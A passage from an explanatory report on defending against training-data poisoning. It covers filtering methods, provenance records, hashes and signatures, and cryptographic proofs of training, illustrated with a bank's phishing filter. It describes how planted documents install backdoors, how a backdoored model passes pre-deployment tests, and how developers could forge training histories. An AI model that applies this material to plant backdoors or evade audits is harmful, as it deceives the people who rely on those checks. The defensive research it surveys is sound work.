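where sim is the similarity of their two lists, from −1 to 1, and τ is a number that controls how much the closest matches dominate. The score for x is then

Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where gⱼ is 1 if image j is planted and 0 if it is clean. The score is therefore the share of the total weight that belongs to planted examples, and the software removes any image that scores at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09, so it has to be much closer to the planted pair than to the clean images before the software removes it.

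Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, with 500 planted images meant to make a model misclassify one picture. Across three attacks at three strengths, SAGE found 480 to 500 of the planted images. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2 per cent of the set, and between a third and a half of those removals were mistakes. The attacks worked in 15 to 100 per cent of trials without a defence and in at most 5 per cent with SAGE. Models trained with SAGE were 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than models trained without a defence.

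The table compares SAGE with three other methods on one of the hardest attacks. Each result is an average over 20 trials.

| Method | Starting point | Images removed | Planted images among them, of 500 | Trials in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 22 confirmed images, two of them planted | 897 | 480 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | All labels are correct | 225 | 39 | 10% |
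| EPIC | Planted images are isolated from the rest | 20,174 | 60 | 5% |
| Meta-Sift | No confirmed images | 1,000 | 51 | 40% |

EPIC stopped the attack as often as SAGE but threw away 40 per cent of the data. A team that looked only at whether the attack failed would rate the two equally. Deep k-NN removed fewer than a tenth of the planted images but still did surprisingly well, which suggests an attack can fail even when most of its examples remain.

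SAGE was less effective in other tests. In a set of 100,000 more varied images, it found only about half of the 250 planted ones, although the attack's success rate still fell from 30 to 10 per cent. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from around 90 per cent to between 13 and 46 per cent. A rival method did better against all four, but models trained on the images it left were wrong about half of the time.

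The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers picked them at random rather than evenly from each category, the software removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. For the phishing filter, choosing evenly would mean confirming some ordinary invoices, newsletters and staff messages, not just the first harmless emails found.

The bigger obstacle is finding two planted examples to start with. A firm that has caught an attacker may have some from its investigation, but one that only suspects an attack would need to search for them. If its analysts could recognise planted examples, finding two would take about 160 random checks on average among the bank's 20,000 emails, and about 8 million among the billion documents. SAGE therefore seems more useful for cleaning up after an attack is discovered than for discovering one. Han and colleagues also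 accept that attackers could try to design examples that evade the comparison, though they argue that their set-up makes this harder.

Screening and sampling can also work together. Suppose a developer had an equally good tool for text, and it flagged nearly all of the 250 planted documents along with 1 per cent of the clean ones. The flagged pile would contain about 10 million documents. A reviewer sampling that pile would need about 120,000 checks, or 2,000 hours, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a planted one, which is a hundredth of the work of sampling the whole set. The developer might also delete the pile unread, since losing 1 per cent of a web crawl would do little harm. This calculation is still hypothetical, because Han and colleagues tested only images, and planted ones made up at least 0.25 per cent of each set, 10,000 times the share in this example.

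### Simple filters for text

Large developers already filter crawled text to improve its quality, and this can remove planted documents even when nobody is looking for them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted text in a training set so that the dataset's owner could later show that someone had trained a model on it. Less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens was enough. The researchers then tried two simple defences against their method.

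The first was a ready-made text-quality classifier from NVIDIA. It rated every planted passage as low quality, so discarding low-quality text would have removed them all. The second was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to look for improbable text. The planted passages had an average perplexity of 8.6, and the researchers concluded that this filter could remove them too.

The first result is more convincing than the second. Bouaziz and colleagues give no perplexity for the clean text, so we can't tell whether 8.6 is unusual. They also don't report how much clean text the quality classifier would have rejected, and they made no effort to disguise their passages, which read as jumbled words. Souly's planted documents also contained gibberish, so a quality filter would probably have caught many of them.

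Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoning survived every data-level filter they tried, though audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

Whether a developer says it can find planted data may depend on which attacker it has in mind. Quality filters take little compute and check every document rather than a sample, and they probably stop careless attackers. They offer much less assurance against an attacker who has tested the planted text on the same filters.

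### Checking the model's answers

A buyer can't filter or sample the training data, but can check what the model produces. Alber, Yang and colleagues examined this approach in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens in a widely used training set with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered set were more likely to make harmful medical statements, yet scored as well as clean models on the usual medical tests.

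The researchers then checked the answers instead of the data. Their software picked out the medical claims in each answer and looked for them in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It flagged any claim it could not match. This caught about 92 per cent of the harmful content, and about one flag in five was a false alarm.

The approach works without access to the training data. It can flag a false claim whether it came from an attacker or an honest mistake, but it can't tell which, so it can't show whether anyone poisoned the data. It also requires a reliable reference. Medicine has large databases of facts that change slowly, but a security team's facts can change overnight, as when a harmless web address starts serving malware. The bank could check some of its language model's answers against a list of known software flaws, but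 checking an answer about whether a new email is genuine would be harder.

Testing a model before use is weaker than checking its answers during use, at least against backdoors. China's standard requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to show that at least 90 per cent of sampled outputs are free of the listed risks. A backdoored model could easily meet the 90 per cent requirement, because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. Testers also can't count on exposing the backdoor with a phrase close to the trigger. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, the models mostly still refused harmful requests when the prompt contained a similar phrase.

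Once an attacker uses the trigger, though, the model gives the wrong answer, and a check on every answer could catch it. The bank could pass each incoming email through a second phishing filter from another supplier, trained on different data, and send any disagreement to an analyst. An email with the odd phrase in its footer would then have to get past both filters to get through unchecked. The bank would pay for two filters and for the analysts' time on disagreements, most of which would probably have nothing to do with an attack.

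## Recording where data came from and how it was changed

Suppose that the supplier of the bank's threat feed calls in June to say that an intruder added false entries to the feed for a week in March. The bank needs to know which of its records came from that supplier in that week and which models it has trained on them since, but it doesn't have to recognise the false entries themselves. It can look up both in a lineage record in minutes, but only if it was already keeping one in March.

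### From delivery to training set

The feed arrives each morning as a file of 5,000 entries. A lineage system records every step between delivery and training.

| Step | What happens | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The file arrives | Supplier, time, hash of the file, the supplier's signature and whether it was valid |
| Storage | The bank keeps an untouched copy | Location and version number |
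| Cleaning | A script removes duplicates and converts dates | Version of the script, its settings, hashes and row counts of the input and output |
| Labelling | An analyst or an automatic rule labels each entry | The analyst's name or the rule's version, and the date |
| Approval | A senior analyst accepts the batch | Name, time and the hash of what she approved |
| Training | The team fine-tunes the model | Version of the training set, training code and the hash of the finished model |

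Suppose the cleaning script usually removes about 400 duplicates, and one day it removes 3,000. The row counts show the date of the change, and the script's version shows whether the bank's own code had changed. If it hadn't, the supplier may have altered something. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) warn in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that suppliers can change their cleaning procedures or the meaning of a field without announcing a new version. A changed setting in the bank's import software, such as how often it retries a failed download, can also alter the training set, even if the source and the training code stay the same.

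Recording only the script's version leaves the record incomplete, because the script depends on other people's software. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up an AI system and found that they relied on 11,508 software packages.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the feed file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

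A hash doesn't show who computed it, so an intruder who can replace a file on the supplier's website can probably also replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature prevents this. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the file's hash with the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. Without the private key, the intruder can't make a valid signature for an altered file.

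The bank also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the supplier, usually a certificate issued by an organisation they both trust. A thief who steals the private key can sign anything, and the signatures will be as valid as the supplier's own.

### Checking one record among a million

If a file's hash no longer matches, the bank knows that something in the file changed but not what. Hashing every record separately would solve this, but the supplier would have to sign and send a long list of hashes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, needs only one signature and still lets the bank check a single record.

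Take four files, A, B, C and D, delivered from Monday to Thursday. The supplier first hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the pair of results. Writing H(x, y) for the hash of x followed by y:

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

The supplier signs only the root. To prove later that Wednesday's file C was part of the set, it hands over C and two hashes, d and p. An auditor computes c from the file, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares the result with the signed root. If anyone had altered C, then c, q and the root would all differ. The auditor does not need to see the other three files.

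Doubling the number of files adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a proof for one record in a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For the billion documents used to train the licensed language model, a proof would take 30 hashes. The bank can also find an altered record in 20 steps by starting at the roots of the old and new trees and following the hashes that differ.

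The proof shows only that a record belongs to the signed set, not that the bank trained its model on that set and nothing else.

### A proposal to stop poisoning with signatures

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane, all at Microsoft, proposed using these tools against poisoning. They adapted a system designed to authenticate photographs, video and audio. They argued that software for detecting poisoned data relies on statistics and will always miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, whereas a hash either matches or doesn't. They observed that public training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an old hash function, and an attacker can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest supplier could show an auditor one file and deliver the other.

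In this design, the dataset's creator writes and signs a manifest, a small file that contains a description of the data and its hashes. Before training, the model's developer checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. A small dataset needs only one hash, but a large one has a hash for each chunk so that several computers can check it at once. The chunks can also match the minibatches, the small groups of examples that a model learns from one after another, so the software can keep checking the data during training. This is awkward because developers usually find the best minibatch size by experiment, and each size needs its own set of hashes.

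Manifests can also point to other manifests. The bank's fine-tuned model would point to the original model and the cleaned feed, and the cleaned feed would point to the raw delivery. Finally, the system writes each manifest, or its hash, to a shared ledger that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone can't establish this order, because a dishonest signer can set a computer's clock to any date.

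The system prevents only attacks that happen after the signing, which is less than the paper's title implies. It would detect an employee's edits to the stored feed or an intruder's changes in transit. But if the March intruder adds false entries before the supplier signs the file, the supplier will sign them along with the rest. Stokes and colleagues describe the system more modestly in their conclusion, as mitigating "one class of data poisoning attacks".

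They also assume that every computer, operating system and tool in the system is secure, which is a strong assumption when the attackers include insiders. They built the system as a web service but report no tests of how many attacks it would stop.

### Lineage events and dataset versions

Current tools each cover part of this design. For recording steps, Darapaneni and colleagues describe OpenLineage as the dominant open standard. It has three types of object. A *job* is a named process, such as "clean the feed". A *run* is one execution of that job, such as the one on 12 March. A *dataset* is data that a run reads or writes. Each object can carry extra blocks of information called facets, such as a list of columns or a row count. The software sends a message when a run starts, finishes or fails. A catalogue then joins these messages into a graph, since one job's output is often another's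 input.

Darapaneni and colleagues demonstrate this on a small table of heart data. Their graph shows that the clean version was made from the raw one by filling in missing values. Someone who opened only the clean table would see no gaps and might not realise that six of its values "were never observed".

Other tools preserve the data itself. DVC stores large files under their hashes and works with Git, the system most programmers use to track changes in code. One Git entry can then identify the exact bytes of every input to a training run. A similar tool, lakeFS, lets a team work from a fixed snapshot of a dataset while the source changes. Many teams combine DVC with MLflow, which logs the settings and results of each run. With these tools, the bank could rebuild the training set as it was on any day in March.

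### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components in a format that software can read. Companies already use these lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty piece of code, and several organisations want to extend them to models and datasets.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of "minimum elements" for AI. The list adds to the elements for all software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners. Ten of the AI elements concern datasets, including a hash, a licence, the sensitivity of the data and its provenance. The provenance entry covers who created the data, how they collected it, and how they processed and labelled it. The bank would know far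 more about its licensed language model if it had a bill of materials with all of these elements filled in.

But the list is voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain. It has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. One small gap is that the list has a field for the algorithm used to hash a model but none for the algorithm used to hash a dataset, which a recipient would need to check the dataset's hash.

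Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that optional elements can't serve as a minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They support the idea and know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such lists internally, but they describe practical use as still "nascent".

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much information is available to fill these lists. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. They then used an open-source tool to build a bill of materials for each model from its public page and files. Every bill contained the required fields, which identify the model and the bill's format, but much of the information specific to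 AI, such as known limitations and safety risks, was sparse or missing.

The perfect score for required fields means little, since the tool probably supplies most of that structure itself. The rest of the score depends only on whether a field has an entry, so a false entry counts as much as a true one. The study left out models with fewer downloads, which may well have even less documentation.

A bill of materials written during training would be better evidence than one assembled afterwards from a web page. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that records the datasets, software environment and hashes during training and then signs the result.

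### Signed claims about training

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a fuller set of six kinds of signed claim about how a model was made, and a checkpoint that uses them.

| Claim | What the bank might record for its fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Version and hash of the feed, and how the team sampled it |
| Code lineage | Exact version of the training script and its configuration |
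| Software environment | Versions of the libraries and the system image |
| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size and random seeds |
| Computing equipment | Type of processor and driver versions |
| Run details | Start and end times, hashes of the log and the finished model |

The developer signs these claims and ties them to the model's hash, so that nobody can attach them to a different model. These signed claims are called attestations. Before a model enters a trusted environment, software examines the claims and scans the files, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model.

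In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site. Its file format allows hidden code to run when the model loads. The checkpoint quarantines the model and records what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the file to a safer format.

Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed claims will usually be available. Without them, the checkpoint relies on scanning and safe file formats, and Tan and colleagues accept that a subtle backdoor could get through. The paper sets out a plan for testing the checkpoint but has no results yet.

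Valid claims can also accompany a bad model. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes control of the computers used for training and plants a backdoor. Those computers then sign the model as usual, and every signature is valid. The buyer is therefore trusting whoever signs for the model rather than the model itself.

Repeating the data preparation is a partial remedy. The bank's cleaning script should produce the same output every time it runs on the same file with the same software, so an auditor can run it again and compare hashes without trusting the computer that did the original work. This check doesn't work for the model because training normally gives slightly different results each time.

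### Signing at the sensor

Data is unprotected until someone first hashes it. One way to shorten this period is to sign data in the device that records it, as some cameras already do. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the first consumer camera to attach signed credentials to its pictures was a Leica sold from 2023. But if the sensor and the signing chip are separate, an attacker can open the device and feed false data into the connection between them.

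Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation to link a physical process*, built a chip that does both jobs. Their prototype measures small voltages and divides the recording into blocks of 10.24 seconds. For each block n, it computes

hashₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ, hashₙ₋₁, flagₙ),

where the flag is 1 for the first block after a reset and 0 otherwise. The chip then signs the hash.

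Before the first block, the chip receives a starting value, hash₀, taken from the newest entry on a public blockchain. Nobody could have known that value earlier, so the recording must have happened after the entry appeared. The user then posts the signature to the blockchain, which timestamps it, so the recording must have happened before that time. In a test on heart muscle cells, the researchers could show that they made the recording between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021. Each hash includes the previous one, so nobody can reorder the blocks or remove one from the middle unnoticed.

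The prototype isn't secure enough for real use. Its designers know its private keys, because the chip can't generate its own, so they could sign invented data. The keys are also shorter than currently recommended. A commercial version could fix both problems, but an attacker could still display a fake image on a screen in front of a signing camera, which would sign its picture of the screen. Cardes and colleagues expect a good sensor to reveal signs of this, and suggest comparing signed data from several instruments, such as a camera and a satellite positioning receiver.

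Signatures can also get lost. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture remove its credentials. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake.

Most of the bank's data doesn't come from a physical sensor. The nearest equivalent would be a mail server that signs each message as it arrives. The signature could prove that the payroll email reached the bank at 9:14 with exactly this text and link, but not that the payroll supplier wrote it, because the server would also sign a fraudster's email.

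### After the supplier's call

In June, the bank searches its record for files that the supplier delivered in the week of the intrusion. It finds seven files containing 35,000 entries, about 32,200 of which remained after cleaning. The record also shows which versions of the training set contain these entries and that the team has trained two models on those versions. The bank can remove the entries and retrain both models. Retraining is necessary because the models have already learned from the entries.

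The hashes show that nobody at the bank altered the files after delivery, and the signatures show that someone with the supplier's key approved them. The order of the versions shows which older model the bank can safely use in the meantime. But in March the record had the right supplier, a valid signature and a matching hash, and nothing in it could have shown that the data entries were false or would harm a model.

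The result depends on how detailed the record is. Suppose another supplier had reported one of the same addresses, and the cleaning script had discarded that report as a duplicate. If the record lists only the first source, the bank will delete an address that the other supplier had confirmed. To avoid this, the bank would have to record both sources for every merged entry.

The lack of such a record became a problem in 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus report that nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

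### Where the trail ends

The bank can trace its fine-tuned model back to the feed it received and the original model it downloaded. Beyond that, it depends on other companies' records. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the traceability gap. Ideally, anyone could list everything that went into a model and everything that later came out of it. But a model can have several parents, for instance when a developer merges two models or trains one to imitate another, and the parents often belong to different organisations.

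Cesarano and Monperrus argue that two things are missing, the first of which is a suitable format. They say the main frameworks for signed software records, in-toto and SLSA, can't represent several parents or a process like training that never repeats exactly. The format may be the easier of the two to supply, because the manifests that Stokes and colleagues designed in 2021 could already point to several parents.

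The second is an agreement on what each company should sign, how much detail to include, and who may see it. Companies have good reasons to resist, since a data licence may forbid them to disclose what they bought, their training methods may be trade secrets, and a detailed list of sources could help someone sue them. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect companies to need both pressure from regulators or customers and methods that reveal as little as possible.

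A hash tree could be one of these methods. The supplier could publish only the signed root and, in a dispute, reveal a single record with its 20 hashes. The bank could then confirm that the record was in the set, but would still know nothing about the records the supplier withheld.

The history of old data is often impossible to recover. If nobody recorded who labelled the emails in the archive from before the merger, no tool can find out now. The bank can hash the archive today so that any later changes can be detected. It can either leave the archive out or use it and mark the origin as unknown. Under the G7 list, authors should likewise write "unknown" in some places, for example if they cannot obtain a model's hash.

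Another weakness is that people can rewrite the records. An administrator with access to both the data and the log can change an entry, compute a new hash and replace the old one. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found a shift from editable logs to records linked by hashes. In one system, the hashes of the data, code, settings and model form a tree, and the root goes on a shared ledger. If an administrator later changes any of them, the new root won't match the one on the ledger. The bank could get much of the same benefit by sending each day's root to its outside auditor, who would only have to keep it.

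### Cost and adoption

Hashes take up little space. A year of the feed is about 1.8 million entries, and their hashes would fill 58 megabytes. Keeping old versions of the data takes more. If the bank stored a 10-gigabyte training set as one file and changed it every day, a tool that keeps every version of each file would accumulate about 3.7 terabytes in a year. Splitting the set into daily files would avoid most of that growth, because the tool would store only the new files each day.

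Staff time probably costs more than storage. Ten minutes a day of a senior analyst's time to review and approve the feed comes to about 61 hours a year, or $4,900 at the $80 an hour assumed earlier. Someone also has to build the system and repair it whenever the supplier changes its format.

There is little direct evidence of how many companies do this. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in real production or over long periods. Their chart of the stages the studies covered shows only one for data labelling, compared with 34 for putting a model into use. This is a serious gap because many errors enter a dataset during labelling. When the two screeners read the full papers to decide which studies to include, their initial agreement was low (a kappa of 0.28), so another team might have chosen a different set.

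Two of the reviewed studies looked at what developers use. Zampetti and colleagues examined 53,925 open-source projects and found that simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for organising a whole pipeline or monitoring a model in use. Developers readily adopted tools that helped them immediately but resisted those that required rebuilding existing systems. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 projects that already used software for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even these projects mostly logged technical measurements and settings, and rarely recorded anything about fairness or privacy.

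Neither study measured data lineage directly, and a bank has stronger legal reasons to keep records than most open-source projects do. Still, the results are consistent with Kiteworks' finding that 77 per cent of organisations couldn't trace where their training data came from. If developers avoid tools that disrupt their work, many teams will have a good log of their experiments but only a partial record of the data used in them.

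Records that people write by hand also become outdated as the data and code change. Nirujan and colleagues describe a tool called DocML that is meant to prevent this. It works inside the notebook software in which many data scientists write code, links the documentation to the code, and prompts them to fill in missing details as they work. For the bank, software could record the times, hashes and versions automatically, but an analyst would still have to write down why she labelled the payroll email as phishing.

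## Proving to an outsider what a model was trained on

Suppose the developer of the bank's licensed language model states in writing that it trained the model on filtered public web pages and licensed text. A signature and a hash can show who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was trained on this data and nothing else. To verify that, the bank or an auditor acting for it needs evidence from the training itself.

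### Repeating the training

The simplest check is to train the model again. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) lists what the developer would have to record, including hashes of the data, its order during training, the training method and the starting values of the parameters. The developer puts all this in a hash tree and signs the root. The auditor checks the data against the tree, repeats the training from the same starting point and compares the result with the developer's model.

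If the auditor's retrained model matches the developer's, the developer has told the truth about which data it used, but that data may still be bad. If the set contains a phishing email labelled "harmless", the auditor will train on the same false label and get the same faulty model. Berghoff stresses that someone must still search the data for planted records. The proposed methods that need less computation all have the same limit.

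Retraining a model in full to check its training data takes as much computing as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Two runs also never end with exactly the same parameters, because of tiny differences in how processors do arithmetic. The developer would also have to hand over all of its data, which trade secrecy or privacy law may prevent.

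### Re-running random stretches

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs much less computing. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's parameters, at regular intervals during training. The auditor picks some of the stretches between checkpoints at random. For each one, she loads the first checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says it used there, and compares her result with the second checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

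‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖),

where W₁ and W₂ are the saved checkpoints, Ŵ is the auditor's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. The mismatch is therefore a share of the distance that the parameters moved. An honest stretch gives a small number, and the auditor has to decide how much to allow for differences between processors.

If a share c of the stretches is false and the auditor re-runs k of them at random, her chance of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, the same formula as for finding a planted email. If 5 per cent are false, re-running 59 gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding one. In a run with 1,000 stretches, that takes about 6 per cent of the compute of a full retraining.

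A developer with only one false stretch among the 1,000 would escape the same 59 checks 94 per cent of the time. In Berghoff's example, five of a run's 2,500 stretches are false, and an auditor who checks 50 will miss all five about nine times in ten. The developer can also hide a lot of training in one false stretch by understating how many steps it contained. The auditor could concentrate on stretches where the parameters moved unusually far, but a careful cheat could spread the movement over neighbouring stretches.

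A backdoor might require very little training data. All 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted in their experiment would fit into one training step of Choi and colleagues' main experiment, which had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. But Souly and colleagues scattered their documents across the training data and did not show that putting them all in one step would create a backdoor.

Proof-of-learning requires the developer to save checkpoints and disclose the data for the stretches of training that an auditor chooses to check. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 terabytes. The developer also mustn't know which stretches the auditor will choose until it can no longer change its records, or it could cheat on the rest.

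### Tying the training run to the data

Later researchers found ways to forge these records. A developer could claim that training began with parameters very close to the final ones. It could also invent examples that move the parameters from one chosen checkpoint to the next. Re-running the training between those checkpoints would reveal nothing wrong, because training on the invented examples does lead to the second checkpoint.

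Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer must convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced the model, even if the developer has more computing power to spend on cheating than the original training took. Their main defence against forgery is to stop the developer from choosing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Both come from a seed, a number that the developer computes from the data:

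s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the records, and r is a random number that lets the developer try several runs. Changing a single record changes the seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of the records. To invent an example that pushes the parameters in a chosen direction, the developer would have to know what the parameters will be when the model reaches that example. The developer can't know this until the dataset is final, when it is too late to add the example.

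The second tool relies on a model's brief overfitting to whatever it has just seen. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d.

On average, this is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. If the history is genuine, the records from the seventh stretch should therefore stand out most at the end of that stretch. The auditor can test this in every stretch without retraining anything. Using 1 per cent of the records, the tests take about 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training, plus the compute needed to re-run any suspicious stretches.

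The researchers tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. The tests detected a training history spliced from two runs, and one whose checkpoints were averages of two others. They could also detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training.

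Extra data is harder to find because the auditor can't test the model's memory of a record she has never heard of. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of the data in a stretch of training, the parameters moved suspiciously far and a re-run confirmed the cheating. But they accept that the method would miss small additions, so it can't yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. An auditor could use it to show that the developer of the bank's model had hidden a large source, but probably not 250 documents.

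The developer must also give the auditor its data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist when training starts. Developers often use reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the method would leave that part of a model's training unchecked.

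### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and parameters. The developer then produces a proof that training on the committed data turned the starting parameters into the final ones. The bank could check this proof without an auditor or access to the records.

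Checking is fast because a few random tests can expose an error anywhere in a huge calculation. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and each result is a long sum of products. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, use a method called sumcheck for these sums. Suppose the developer claims that

S = Σ f(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ),

where the sum covers every combination of zeros and ones, or 2ⁿ terms in all. The developer sends a short polynomial g(x), which should equal the same sum with x in place of b₁. The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = S, picks a random number r, and asks the developer to prove in the same way that g(r) is the sum over the remaining variables. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the bank needs the value of f at only one random point, and the commitment lets the developer prove that value.

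If S is false, g must be false too. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, and the bank picks r from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the bank will almost certainly detect the false claim. In practice, a hash function supplies the random numbers, so the developer can put its side of the exchange in one file. Additional cryptography hides the values that sumcheck alone would reveal.

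*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning. The developer commits to a hash tree that covers each example and its source, licence and preprocessing. For every training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the committed set and that the update followed the declared rules. Software then combines these proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The developer can also prove that it respected a limit on, say, the number of medical examples.

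Proving each step took 17 to 31 seconds, but these times are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the model's size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists the size as "not reported" in its comparison of such systems.

Liao and colleagues give more useful measurements, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Both systems use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of new ones. On one data-centre processor, proving one training step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four. Committing to the parameters took another 156 to 554 seconds. The researchers describe proving as about a thousand times slower than ordinary training, but their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds for proving and 0.89 for training, give a ratio of about 140.

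Even if proving takes only 140 times as long as training, the delay is large. Suppose a supplier fine-tuned that model on one week of the bank's threat feed, about 32,200 entries, one at a time. At these speeds, training would take 8 hours and proving it would take 45 days, though several processors could share the work. The proof would also take the original model as given, so it would provide no evidence about the data used to train that original model.

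Proofs for pre-training are further off. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image-recognition network, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *zkLLMPoT*. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) take a more hopeful view in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but their scheme is still a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware, according to Liu and Sharma (2026) in *Training Witnesses*.

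A buyer should also check what a "proof of training" proves. Liang and colleagues need much less time, 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, because they prove only how well the finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses. The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The proof is useful evidence of the model's quality, but it doesn't cover the training data.

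*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### Showing that data was not used

The bank may care more about what the developer left out. For example, if criminals leaked its customers' emails online, it might want to know that the developer never trained the model on those emails. Liu and Sharma, whose paper appeared in September 2026, also designed their system to check for this kind of omission.

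The software runs alongside the training program. At every step, it takes fingerprints of the parameters and the data and adds them to a chain of signed records. To fingerprint the parameters quickly, it multiplies them by a fixed, narrow table of numbers and hashes the much smaller result. After recording each step, it uses a hash of the record to determine whether to re-run that step, with a probability of 1 per cent in the main tests. The developer can't predict which steps the software will re-run.

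The chain is supposed to cover every update, and it includes hashes of all the short passages in the training text. If none of the hashes from a leaked email appear in it, the model didn't train on that text. The search matches only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase.

For a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, the system lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. It almost always detected when data had been added, removed or swapped in amounts known to do harm, but the researchers had spread these changes evenly over the run. By the formula for random checks, a cheat that affects 299 steps has a 95 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 1 per cent for a cheat that affects a single step.

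The guarantee also rests on Liu and Sharma's strong assumption that the developer can't copy or alter a deliberately obscured program inside the recording software, even though the developer controls the computer on which the software runs. A version that used a full cryptographic proof instead of the obscured program would be slower. The bank would also need the model's parameters to confirm that the record belongs to this model, so it couldn't confirm this for a model that it can access only over the internet.

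### A verifier who trains a second model

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system for scientists to check each other's models. Both scientists train under the same published plan. The verifier compares statistics from the two runs, then re-runs ten random 50-step stretches from the other scientist's checkpoints.

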